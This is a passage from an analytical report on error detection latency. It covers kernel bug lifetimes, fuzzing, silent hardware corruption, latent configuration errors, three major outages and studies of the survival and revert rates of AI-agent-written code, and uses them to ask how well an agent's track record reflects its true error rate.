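The evidence Ding and Le Goues give doesn't support their description of detection times as exponential. They cite a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁸, but in the usual form of that test, a value that small means the data do not fit. Their median detection times also range from 1.8 days for memory leaks to 32 days for timeouts, and combining types found quickly with types found slowly produces a longer tail than a single exponential.

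Syzbot continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) studied how much of the delay in finding a bug comes from slow searching and how much from the fuzzer being unable to find the bug at all. For each of 559 bugs, they rebuilt old versions of the kernel and the fuzzer to find the earliest date on which the fuzzer could have triggered the bug. On average, a bug existed for 331 days before Syzbot could have found it and another 74 days before Syzbot did, 405 days in total.

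For some time, the fuzzer could not have found about two thirds of the bugs. Often it lacked a description of the system calls it needed to make. For example, a memory leak in the nilfs file system dated from August 2014, but Syzbot could not test nilfs until somebody added the descriptions in September 2020. It found the leak 57 days later. Other bugs were missed because a more frequent crash stopped the fuzzer before it reached them, or because they did no visible damage until an unrelated kernel change made them cause crashes.

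Both parts of the 405 days are probably too low. Bursey and colleagues counted the hidden period only from July 2017, when Syzbot started, and they left out bugs that were hard to reproduce, many of which depend on precise timing. They estimate that doubling the fuzzer's machines would cut the 74 days to about 50. It wouldn't shorten the hidden period, because a fuzzer has no chance of finding a bug it can't reach. For the same reason, months of fuzzing without a crash are no evidence that such bugs are absent.

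The table puts these results side by side. Lifetimes that end at the fix are slightly longer than the latency to detection.

| Study | Sample | Clock runs from … to … | Median | Mean | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu, full history | 125,183 fixed kernel bugs | faulty commit to fix | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 13.5% over 5 years |
| Qu, 2025 fixes | 9,876 fixed kernel bugs | faulty commit to fix | 1.0 years | 2.8 years | 19.4% over 5 years |
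| Chou and colleagues | 786 kernel bugs found by checkers | first to last version containing the bug | 1.25 years | 1.8 years | 30–40% over 2 years |
| Palix and colleagues | 3,146 kernel faults found by checkers | first to last version containing the fault | about 2 years | 2.5–3.0 years | about 20% over 3 years |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities | faulty commit to fix | 438 days | not given here | a third over 3 years |
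| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 vulnerabilities | first faulty commit to last fix | 2.8 years (from the exponential fit) | about 4 years | 29% over 5 years (from the fit) |
| Keller and colleagues | 8,048 OSS-Fuzz bugs | faulty commit to fix | 324 days | not given here | 41% over 1 year |
| Ding and Le Goues | 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs | first failing version to report | 5 days | not given here | timeouts: median 32 days |
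| Bursey and colleagues | 559 Syzbot bugs | faulty commit to detection | not given here | 405 days | hidden for 331 of the 405 days |

### Why some bugs surface sooner

In Qu's data, bug lifetimes vary considerably by type. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations, last longest.

| Type of kernel bug | Mean lifetime | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
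| Integer overflow | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Use of freed memory | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Null pointer | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Deadlock | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |

Qu assigned the types by searching the commit messages for keywords. A follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), reports that about 68,000 bugs matched no type. Every type in the table has a mean lifetime above the overall mean of 2.1 years, so the bugs outside the table must have shorter lifetimes on average.

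Studies disagree about whether some types of vulnerability last longer than others. Ding and Le Goues quote median lifetimes from Li and Paxson of 660 days for numeric errors and 781 for buffer overflows, compared with 438 for all types. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types within a single project. Some types may seem to last longer because they are common in projects where every kind of bug lasts a long time.

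How long a bug stays hidden may depend more on how visibly it fails than on its formal type. Palix and colleagues rated each kind of fault by how likely it was to crash or hang the kernel in normal use, and the kinds rated highest had the shortest lifetimes, down to about one year. How hard a fault was to spot in the source code made little difference. This would also explain Qu's two extremes. A deadlock stops the system and somebody notices, while a race condition can corrupt data quietly and cause a failure somewhere else.

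Bugs also surface sooner in code that runs often. In Qu's data, the mean lifetime was 4.2 years in drivers for the CAN bus, which connects electronics in vehicles and factories, and 4.0 years in SCTP, a little-used network protocol. It was 1.4 years in graphics drivers and 1.1 years in BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. Graphics and BPF also get more fuzzing, so their shorter bug lifetimes could be due to use, testing or both. The Syzbot data partly avoid this problem because the same fuzzer tested all the code. Once Syzbot was able to reach a bug, it took about 39 days to find it in the kernel's core directory, whose code most test programs run, and 85 to 100 days in drivers, file systems and networking.

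Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant drop in the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities after projects adopted fuzzers, even though OSS-Fuzz reports most new bugs within a week. Both findings can hold because a new fuzzer also finds old bugs, and each one raises the average lifetime of the bugs that get fixed. A project can therefore find new bugs much faster while that average stays the same or even rises.

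Qu found that bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their author fixed them and 2.59 years when someone else did, and argues that developers should keep long-term ownership of their code. Familiarity with the code probably helps, but the gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Authors are most likely to still be working on code soon after they write it, so bugs found early are also more likely to be fixed by their author.

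Whether a bug's lifetime is measured to its detection or to its fix matters mainly when detection is fast. In OSS-Fuzz, the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days, about as long as detection took. For kernel bugs that last two years, a few weeks of repair time make little difference. A worse problem with measuring to the fix is that it leaves out known but unfixed bugs. When Ding and Le Goues collected their data, 22% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs had no confirmed fix. In a track record, these bugs count as known errors from the day they are reported.

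### Which latencies to assume

For ordinary bugs in a large, busy codebase, the 2025 kernel fixes are a reasonable model, but they need a distribution with many early discoveries and a long tail. A common choice is the Weibull distribution,

F(a) = 1 − e^(−(a/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, this is the exponential distribution, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls with age. With k = 0.6 and λ = 1.84 years, the median is 1.0 years, the mean is 2.8, and 6% of bugs last more than ten years, all close to Qu's figures. The share lasting more than five years comes out slightly low, at 16% instead of 19.4%.

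The next table shows φ for an agent that does the same amount of work every day. The values for race conditions use a Weibull distribution fitted to Qu's mean and median. The values for fuzzed code use an exponential distribution for simplicity, so they are somewhat too high for the slower types of bug.

| Kind of error | Assumed latency | φ after 30 days | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
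| Crashes in continuously fuzzed code | median 5 days | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Ordinary bugs in a large codebase | median 1 year, mean 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Race conditions | median 2.6 years, mean 5.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Security vulnerabilities | mean 4 years | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The earlier illustration's mean latency of 90 days, which gave a φ of 0.76 after a year, is therefore optimistic for all but well-tested code. If 2% of an agent's changes to a kernel-like codebase contain an ordinary bug, people will know of about a third of those bugs after a year, so the observed error rate will be 0.7%.

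These values of φ are more likely to be too high than too low. Measuring until a bug is fixed makes them slightly too low, but the data mostly leave out undiscovered bugs and come from programs with many users and reviewers. An internal tool with a dozen users probably has more in common with the CAN drivers. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns code that people wrote, and an AI agent may make a different mix of mistakes.

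The mix of errors matters because φ for a whole record is the average of its values for each kind of error, weighted by how many errors of each kind the agent makes. Suppose half of an agent's errors are crashes that a fuzzer catches and half are ordinary bugs. After 30 days, φ is about 0.43, and nine out of ten known errors are crashes. A team that looked only at the known errors would conclude that its agent mostly makes the kind of error that surfaces within a week.

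## Errors that wait for a trigger: corrupted data and wrong configuration

Researchers measure bug lifetimes in days or years, but an error surfaces only when something uses the faulty part. A corrupted record surfaces when a program reads it, a bad backup when somebody tries to restore it, and a wrong emergency setting when there is an emergency.

### Exposure and calendar time

An error's exposure is the number of occasions on which it could have shown. If each occasion reveals the error with probability q, the chance that it is still hidden after k occasions is (1 − q)^k. When the occasions come at random, at an average rate of r per day, latency is exponential with a mean of

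τ = 1/(rq)

The mean latency τ in the earlier formulas therefore depends on both the error and how people use the system. Suppose a function fails on one call in 50. A program that calls it ten times a day will hit the error after five days on average, and one that calls it once a month will take about four years.

If k is zero, the error is certain to still be hidden, however much time has passed. A year without a failure is then equally likely whether or not the error exists, so it is no evidence either way. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent set up the nightly backup wrongly, in a way that only a restore would reveal. After a year in which nobody restored anything, the chance is still 10%. If a wrong setup makes nine in ten restores fail, a single successful restore would cut the chance to about 1%.

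The rule of three works only for changes whose errors would have shown up by now. Suppose an agent made 1,000 configuration changes last year and nobody has found an error in any of them. Of these, 950 took effect immediately and would have failed visibly, so the 95% upper bound on their error rate is 0.3%. The other 50 control what happens when a data center fails, and no data center has failed since they were made. The rule gives no bound for those 50, and all of them could be wrong. Pooling all 1,000 changes would wrongly apply the 0.3% bound to settings that have never been used.

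Errors that share a trigger also surface together. If data centers fail at random, once every two years on average, 61% of years pass without a failure. In those years a careful agent and a careless one have the same record for this kind of work. When a failure does happen, all 50 settings are used at once, and if ten are wrong, ten errors appear in the record on the same day. F(a) rises smoothly in the earlier formulas because it is an average over many possible histories, but a real record of such work tends to stay flat and then jump.

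### Wrong results without an alarm

The best measurements of silent data corruption concern faulty hardware, because a company can run the same calculation on hundreds of thousands of machines and compare each result with the known answer. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, explain that these errors occur when a defect affects a part of a circuit that has no error-checking logic. The defect can flip as little as one bit, or it can make the processor execute the wrong instructions.

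*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one such processor at Facebook. It was part of a cluster that decompressed stored files. The software first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. The processor wrongly returned zero for some files, so the software never wrote them to the output database. The loss surfaced only when an application needed the missing files, and the faulty machine's logs showed no errors.

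The engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59 of the processor. When it calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and rounded down, it returned 0 instead of 156. For 1.1 to the power of 52, it correctly returned 142. The core could have calculated powers all day without revealing the fault if it never received one of the bad inputs. A count of how often the function ran would therefore have greatly overstated how well the core had been tested. Once the engineers knew the trigger, they reduced 430,000 lines of machine code to a 60-line test, which exposed more faulty machines.

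In more than 18 months of testing, Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, or very roughly one machine in a thousand. Google calls such parts "mercurial cores", and Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes an estimate by Google's researchers of a few per several thousand machines. One of Google's cores encrypted data incorrectly, and only that core could decrypt it. A test that encrypted and then decrypted a file on that core would have passed.

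*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least ten times as many defective chips pass factory tests as the industry aims for.

Storage has the same problem. In 2007, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data across 3,000 machines over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or about one byte in 800 million. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, adds that corruption was ten times as common on cheaper "nearline" disks as on enterprise drives. CERN could measure the corruption because it was looking for it, but most stored data sit unread for long periods.

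An AI agent can corrupt data on healthy hardware. Suppose an agent's script for converting dates of birth swaps the day and the month whenever both are 12 or lower. About 36% of birthdays would change, and the database would accept them all because the wrong dates are still valid dates. Each error would stay hidden until a trigger exposed it, such as a failed identity check, and some might never be exposed.

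### Faults in AI hardware

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations, for weeks or months. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their software, Aegis, looks for inconsistent results during training and then confirms suspected errors by comparing repeated calculations. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs.

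That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A single GPU running continuously would take about 220 years to reach that total, but a job on 10,000 GPUs reaches it in eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so a record based on visible failures would have missed at least 15 of them. Other checks found a faulty GPU that Aegis had missed, and Lei and colleagues can't rule out further cases.

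These faults surface at widely varying times. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Testing before deployment had exposed 25% of the faults. Another 25% surfaced within the first two months of use, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. These shares are rough because the sample is small, and the delays may look too short because faults that had not yet surfaced could not be counted (right truncation).

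Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to aging. They report that error rates usually rise once a GPU starts to fail, and that the manufacturer's analysis points to gradual changes in electrical resistance. But they also found that many faults appear only with particular operations and input values, so some of the late ones may have been present from the start and gone unnoticed until a job used the right combination. The latency depends on when the fault began. If a GPU develops a fault after eleven months and someone finds it in the twelfth, the latency is about a month and the first eleven months of clean results were genuine.

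Even the right workload doesn't always trigger a fault. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one GPU they knew to be faulty, and it went wrong once. If the chance is 2% per run, a tester would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For the rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues studied, which affected about one replay in 100 million, the tester would need about 300 million replays. Another GPU failed a diagnostic test, passed every test after a reboot, and failed again a month later.

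Intermittent faults are also easy to blame on the wrong cause. At ByteDance, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state, and in six of them the training loss jumped suddenly, at different points. Zheng and colleagues say engineers usually suspect the software first and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. If an AI agent had written the training code, engineers might well have added the fault to its track record during that search.

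### Periodic scans

A team can look for errors on a schedule instead of waiting for ordinary use to trigger them. Storage systems read every block of a disk and check it against a stored checksum, a short number computed from the data. Data centers run test calculations with known answers.

If a scan runs every S days and always catches a certain kind of error, and that error is equally likely to arise at any time between scans, the average delay before detection is S/2 days. According to Meta (2025), its Fleetscanner tool covers every machine every 45 to 60 days, usually during maintenance. For a fault that the tool always catches, the average delay is therefore about 22 to 30 days. Another tool, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days.

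For an agent whose errors surface only through such scans, F(a) rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over S days. With steady work for T days, averaging F gives

φ = T/(2S) if T is shorter than S, and φ = 1 − S/(2T) otherwise

If a team tests its backups once a year, φ for backup errors is 0.12 after 90 days and 0.5 after a year. With monthly tests, φ is already 0.83 after 90 days. A perfect scan also limits latency to S days, but latency has no limit when an error waits for a random trigger.

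Few scans are perfect. If each scan has an independent chance c of catching the error, the average delay is

S × (1/c − 1/2)

If a scan runs every 60 days and catches half of the errors, an error goes undetected for 90 days on average, compared with 30 if the scan caught them all. This assumes that each scan has the same chance of catching an error that earlier scans missed. If the scan always catches one half of the errors and never catches the other half, every scan after the first finds nothing, which looks reassuring even though half of the errors are still there.

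Meta (2022) reports that within 15 days, tests running alongside normal work found 70% of the corruption that maintenance-time tests might take six months to find. Only the slower maintenance-time tests found the remaining 30%. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* gives a slightly different breakdown for one family of defects. The slower tests covered 93% of it, including 23% that the faster tests couldn't reach, and only the faster tests covered the other 7%. These percentages exclude faults that neither method can trigger.

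Screening machines before they enter service also removes the faults that a later scan is good at finding. When Lei and colleagues ran the GPU manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults, the tests caught only two, although an earlier report had put the share at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict tests that all eight machines had passed before entering service. A test's success rate on new hardware is therefore a poor guide to how many faults it will find in machines that have already passed it.

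The scan interval affects repair as well as measurement. If a company scans its data every 60 days but keeps backups for only 30, half of the corrupted files will have been corrupt for more than 30 days when a scan finds them, and no correct copy of those files will be left.

Checksums would not catch the swapped birthdays. The script changed the dates before the database computed the checksum, so the stored data match it. A scan can find this kind of error only if someone has kept an independent source to compare the data with, such as the original file.

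### Settings that nothing has used yet

Many programs check the settings they need at startup, but often don't check the settings that control what happens after a failure until something fails. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) call wrong values in these settings latent configuration errors.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to phone technical support when it crashes. One of its settings gives the location of the dialing program. If that location is wrong, the main program still starts and runs normally. The mistake appears only after a crash, when the call fails and the program prints an apology instead. The setting's exposure is the number of crashes, so the more reliable the rest of the program is, the longer the error stays hidden.

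Colyer (2016), in a summary also titled *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage*, calls these errors disproportionately responsible for serious production failures. They do so much damage because they surface when something else has already gone wrong. An error rate that counts every wrong setting equally does not reflect this. One wrong logging level and one wrong failover address add the same amount to an agent's true error rate, but the wrong failover address could turn a short outage into a long one.

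Xu and colleagues propose checking such settings when the program starts. In the phone example, the program would look for the dialing program at startup and report immediately if it was missing, so the error would surface on the first day without waiting for a crash. Their tool generates these checks automatically by imitating the code that will use the setting later. They report that it found 31% more latent configuration errors than existing tools.

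Some wrong settings look valid on their own. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that tools that check only the values can't detect changes that break the code or violate a hidden constraint. It proposes testing the program's code together with the changed settings instead.

Configuration drift can break a hidden constraint even when no single change looks wrong. Suppose a database accepts 5,000 connections, and the documentation lists 40 servers with up to 100 connections each, or 4,000 in total. In March, an engineer adds five servers, which raises the maximum to 4,500. In June, an AI agent raises the limit per server to 110, which brings the maximum to 4,950. Nobody updates the documentation, so when another agent plans to add two servers in September, it calculates a new maximum of 4,200 and the change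 looks safe. The real maximum would be 5,170, which is more than the database accepts.

The database doesn't refuse connections until a busy day when nearly every server uses all of its own. The September change crossed the limit, but it would have been harmless if the documentation had been correct. It counts as the agent's error only if the agent could have read the live settings, in which case a careful reviewer would have expected it to do so.

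A team can find drift by regularly comparing live settings with the documented ones. If the comparison always detects a given difference, the average delay before detection is again half the interval between comparisons. But the comparison doesn't show which of two differing values is right, and it misses a wrong value that appears in both places.

### Three outages and the day before

Three recent outages began with faults that had caused no trouble in testing or everyday use. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the date of its outage in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Willison (2025) quotes at length from Google's report on the Google Cloud outage. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, published a detailed account on the day of its outage.

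| Outage | Fault introduced | Failure | Delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 28 February 2024 | 19 July 2024 | 142 days | A detection rule that used a 21st input |
| Google Cloud | 29 May 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 14 days | A policy with blank fields |
| Cloudflare | Date not published | 18 November 2025 | Unknown | A change in database permissions |

CrowdStrike's security software runs on Windows computers and regularly receives new detection rules. In February 2024 it gained a new type of rule with 21 input fields, but the code that evaluated the rules supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because all the automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the first rules that customers received, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing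 value. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field. The software read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed on millions of computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

As of 18 July, CrowdStrike had released such rules four times since March, with no recorded failures. It says it released the July rules partly because the earlier ones had succeeded. But even if all four releases had been fair trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate would have been 53%. The millions of computers that ran the rules don't make the sample much larger, because they all ran the same ones. And none of the four releases was a fair trial of the 21st field, because none of them exercised it.

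CrowdStrike also had a program that checked each rule before release, but it was based on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it could not catch this fault. The company has since added tests that put a specific value in every field. Such a test could have exposed the fault in February.

The Google Cloud fault was in Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's services comply with customers' policies and quotas. Google added a quota check and released it region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and spread around the world within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of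 user reports about Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

By 11 June, the release had reached region after region without an incident. The new code hadn't run in any of them, so this clean record was not a series of successful trials. A longer rollout would have helped only if it had happened to include a policy change of the right kind. The 14-day delay also mostly reflects when that policy arrived. If it had arrived in September, the same fault would have taken more than three months to surface.

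At Cloudflare, a database query produced a file for the bot-detection software every five minutes. The query worked correctly only if it had access to just one set of tables. On 18 November, the company changed the database's permissions so that users could also see the underlying tables, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The bot software could accept up to 200 entries and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded 200 entries, the software crashed and websites returned error pages. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some of the files were still good.

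A query that runs every five minutes runs about 105,000 times a year. On 17 November, its author could have pointed to a very long series of successful runs, none of which had tested the assumption about the tables. The limit of 200 had also gone untested, because a file with 60 entries never comes near it.

In a simple track record, this outage would probably count against whoever changed the permissions, with a latency of less than half an hour. But the older code was at least partly to blame. The query may have been correct until its surroundings changed. The crash is harder to excuse, because whoever set the limit knew that a file could exceed it and still left the resulting error unhandled.

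Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash on the oversized file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots turned away real people. Without the crashes elsewhere, Cloudflare might have learned of this silent data corruption only when customers complained.

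## What happens to AI-written code after it is accepted

Nearly all of the latencies described so far come from faulty hardware or code that people wrote. Since 2025, researchers have also been able to follow the work of AI coding agents, because many agents leave their name in a project's version history. Much of this research follows a change only until it is merged, or accepted into the main codebase. A few studies have tracked the code over the following weeks and months.

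### Acceptance and the next 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines 37,623 pull requests that five coding agents and a comparison group of people opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and follows the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Share of merged ones with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
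| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Reviewers accepted Copilot's changes far less often than changes written by people, but three months later Copilot's revert rate did not differ significantly from the rate for people. The same was true of Cursor and Claude Code, while Codex's rate was significantly lower and Devin's was significantly higher. A low acceptance rate can improve an agent's later record, because changes that reviewers reject can't cause problems afterwards.

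### Six months of bug fixes

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line of code that agents and people added between May 2025 and May 2026 to 182 open-source projects that used agents regularly. They recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted each line, and sorted those commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or tidying the format.

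Agent lines changed at about the same rate as human lines in the same project (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent lines received corrective changes, including bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, at 1.49 times the human rate (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Most of the difference came from bug fixes. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

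The overall rates were similar partly because a few other kinds of change were less common in agent-written lines. Formatting commits changed these lines about half as often as they changed human-written ones, and commits for releases or build settings also changed them less often. For most other kinds of change, such as new features and refactoring, the study found no clear difference.

The hazard ratio, which accounts for the age of lines and compares lines within the same project, shows no advantage in how long agent code lasts. The raw totals give a different impression, with 75.8% of agent lines still unchanged when the study ended, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines were younger on average, so later commits had had less time to change them.

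Someone who counted bug fixes only 10 or 30 days after the merge would have correctly concluded that agent code was getting more of them, because the two curves separate almost immediately and then run roughly parallel. But the totals would have been too low for both groups, and the ratio between them could have been misleading. For example, if bug fixes had touched 1% of human lines by day 30 and the gap had already reached its final 1.3 percentage points, the agent rate would have been more than twice the human rate. By day 180 it was about 1.5 times the human rate. Xia and Miller found no clear difference between the hazard ratios for corrective changes before and after day 21, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

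An early gap can also arise when agents and people make the same number of bugs, if people find the agents' bugs sooner. Suppose human bugs in these projects surface as slowly as bugs in the Linux kernel, where 36% surface within 180 days according to the distribution fitted earlier to the 2025 fixes. Agents that made as many bugs as people would still reach 4.0% by day 180 if their bugs surfaced about two and a half times as fast. The human total would then catch up over the following years, after this study had ended.

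Some early "bug fixes" may be continuations of unfinished work. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. In a different set of projects, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that when Devin changed its own code, it typically did so 2.8 days after the merge. Of the 20 such changes they read, 14 continued the original task or belonged to a series of similar ones. If a developer merges an agent's work in small steps and corrects it along the way, the version history will contain many quick fixes, but few will be for errors that anyone had overlooked.

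Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The same pattern held for commits made by people, so people were doing some of the extra repair work. Agent code also changed more, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This association is barely statistically significant, and unreviewed merging and five other project characteristics together explain 6% of the variation between projects.

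### How the choice of method changes the answer

Rahman and colleagues followed the code from 2,802 pull requests, which 215 projects had merged before August 2025, until the end of that year. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to track a line and whether to count lines or whole pull requests. They treated Devin separately from the other four agents, which work under closer human supervision.

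Code from the supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions. In another 19, there was no significant difference, and in one, people changed the agents' code sooner. For Devin, 40 of 44 versions showed no significant difference, but the estimates varied widely.

| How the analysis counts Devin's code | Hazard ratio against human code |
|---|---|
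| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| The same, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

One pull request contained 36,537 lines, or 42% of all the code from Devin, and later commits changed only 4.8% of it. When each line counts once, this pull request largely determines the result.

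The estimate for Devin changed to 1.70 in the last row because the longer follow-up requirement excluded more recent pull requests, including the very large one. When Rahman and colleagues kept the remaining pull requests and cut the follow-up to five months, the ratio was 1.72, so the 1.70 is not evidence that problems with Devin's code show up late.

They also re-ran the designs of five published studies on their own data. With Xia and Miller's design, they too found no significant difference in the overall rate of change. The result for corrective changes depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. When they relied mainly on keywords in the commit message, agent code received fewer corrections than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.68. When language models classified the commits, agent code received more corrections, with a hazard ratio of 1.37. Neither result was statistically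 significant.

The language models classified commits more accurately than the keyword rules did. Rahman and colleagues labeled 618 commits by hand and measured each classifier's agreement with those labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.7, roughly the level of agreement between two people. The language models' result of 1.37 therefore deserves more weight than the keyword rules' 0.68, and it is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Xia and Miller's own classifier, which combined rules with a language model, scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits. The re-run therefore weakens their finding less than the change of direction suggests, but it doesn't confirm it.

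Rahman and colleagues also measured what share of the commits that changed each group's code were corrective. After they adjusted for classification errors, the share was about 24% each for supervised agents, Devin and people. With shares this similar, agents' code would have a higher rate of corrections only if it also changed more often overall, and in these data it didn't.

The other published study designs also give mixed results. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits were somewhat more likely to keep all their lines for up to three weeks. Rahman and colleagues applied a version of Popescu and colleagues' design to their own data, comparing code only within the same project, and found a difference from human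 code only for Copilot, whose code lasted longer.

The length of follow-up mattered here too. In the first 30 days after a merge, lines written by the supervised agents changed at 1.20 times the human rate, which was not a significant difference. Between day 30 and day 90, they changed at 0.45 times the human rate. A 30-day study would have found, at most, weak evidence that the agents' code was less stable than human code.

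### Why a changed line is a poor proxy for an error

Most of these studies count changed lines because version histories record them automatically, but many changes have nothing to do with errors. One commit in lingo.dev, a translation tool, changed only the style of 128 lines that Devin had written. The keyword rules counted it as corrective because its title, "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", begins with "fix". Across all the code that Rahman and colleagues followed, 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only whitespace.

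An error can also disappear without any change to the faulty line. In Intel's librealsense, which supports the company's depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined it. Liu and colleagues report that the script stayed broken for more than three weeks, until the maintainer added the missing definition near the top of the file. The line that caused the crash did not change, so a study of line survival would count it as a success.

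The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of the number of errors. A developer who fixes one wrong condition may rewrite the 40-line function around it, and all 40 lines then count as corrected. The 4.0% and 2.7% from Xia and Miller are therefore not error rates. A track record is measured in actions, and the same 40 lines might come from one faulty action or from several, most of them correct.

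Gurov describes the mistake of treating a line of code as gone when somebody has only moved or edited it. In Gurov's data, which come from 120 TypeScript projects and not specifically from AI-written code, 8.3 million deleted lines survived in another file or in a revised form. Counting them as gone would cut the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3.

Misattributing moved code would also distort an agent's track record. Suppose an agent writes a faulty line in January, a colleague moves it to another file in June, and someone fixes it in July. A tool that loses track of the line in June will attribute the error to the colleague and record a latency of one month instead of six. Rahman and colleagues tested a common shortcut, following code by line number alone, and found that only 36% of the changes it reported were real.

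Gurov's other mistake is to lump together all the ways a line can be changed or deleted. About a quarter of the lines disappeared along with their whole file or in a large deletion, usually because of a decision about a feature or module. About a fifth changed in small local edits. Gurov's models predicted the local edits moderately well, ranking 71% of pairs of lines within a project in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to 56% when any change counted. Xia and Miller's results show the same effect, since their overall ratio of 1.11 combines more bug fixes with fewer formatting, release and build changes. An analysis that counted only changed lines would have missed the difference in bug fixes.

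### What a revert rate can show

A revert is stronger evidence of an error than a changed line, because somebody decided that the project was better off without the change. Reverts are also easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines them at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, each developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly.

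He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI, and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team can therefore have more failures to deal with even if the share of pull requests that get reverted stays steady or falls.

Growth in pull requests by itself also lowers the revert share, since a revert comes later than the change it undoes. The company's pull request volume roughly tripled in a little over a year, doubling about every eight months. Under the formula for growing work, the revert share would be about 8% lower than at constant volume if reverts came 30 days after the original change on average, and 20% lower if they came after 90 days. He and colleagues mention this dilution among their caveats.

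Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. If less human review had let through many more obviously broken changes, the revert rate should have risen. It stayed flat, which He and colleagues reasonably take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add that reverts miss many defects and incidents.

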